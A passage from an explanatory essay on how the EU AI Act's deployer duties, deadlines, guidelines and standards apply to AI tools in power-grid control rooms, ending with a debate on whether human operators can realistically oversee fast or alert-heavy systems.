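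Article 26 requires the company, as deployer, to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the company controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. For the overload indicator, this could include keeping an accurate record of which lines are in service. The company must also monitor the system, keep the system logs it controls for at least six months, and inform workers before introducing the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities.

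### Dates, guidelines and standards at the end of 2026

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply that August. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirmed in December that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, which include the grid tools in point 2. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the legislation listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices.

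Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An indicator installed in November 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting the new requirements. It may be hard to decide whether retraining its model counts as a significant design change.

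The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and the consultation closed in July. It had not adopted a final version by 20 November, but the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) had reported that it planned to do so by the end of the year. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still follow the guidelines, so a change to the outage-warning example could decide the status of many control room tools.

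Technical standards are also late. A provider is presumed to comply with part of the Act if it follows a harmonised standard for that part, meaning one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one such standard was available. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management under Article 17, so following it gives no presumption of compliance on displays or oversight.

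A separate standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and accepted comments until 7 October. The draft's table of contents includes testing for automation bias, support for interpreting output, and situations in which a person cannot intervene in real time. These headings are more specific than Article 14, but the final requirements may differ.

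### Is the operator a realistic safeguard?

Critics argue that oversight rules rely too much on a person who may be unable to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so. Ringstad and colleagues criticize approaches that treat operators as the ultimate barrier and assume they can exercise meaningful control.

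If the trip system disconnects a line within a tenth of a second, for example, no operator can overrule it in time. A stop button may leave the line unprotected, so stopping the system safely would probably require a conventional relay to take over. The operator can decide beforehand when to enable the system, and engineers can review its trips afterwards, but neither can correct an individual decision before it takes effect.

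Defenders can reply that the Act does not leave safety to the operator. Article 14 requires the provider to design for oversight, and Article 26 requires the deployer to supply training, authority and support. Other articles cover risk management and accuracy. A company cannot meet these duties just by assigning someone to monitor the system. Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight among several people. An operator may correct individual outputs in real time, while developers look for declining performance over weeks and compliance staff enforce the rules.

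The reply is right about the text, but the text leaves a lot to the deployer. If an indicator raises 60 alerts in an eight-hour shift and each takes four minutes to check, checking them all would take half the shift, on top of the operator's other work. Article 26 requires "necessary support" but sets no limit on workload, and it leaves the company free to organize its own staff. A company can let its operators override a tool, but it cannot give them authority over a neighbouring company, the authority MISO lacked in 2003.

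Simulator tests that give operators wrong advice, like those suggested for nuclear crews, would reveal this problem only if they included as many alerts as a normal shift. If operators then miss the errors, the company may need to reduce the number of alerts, add staff or change the display, since more training would not give operators the four hours they lack.
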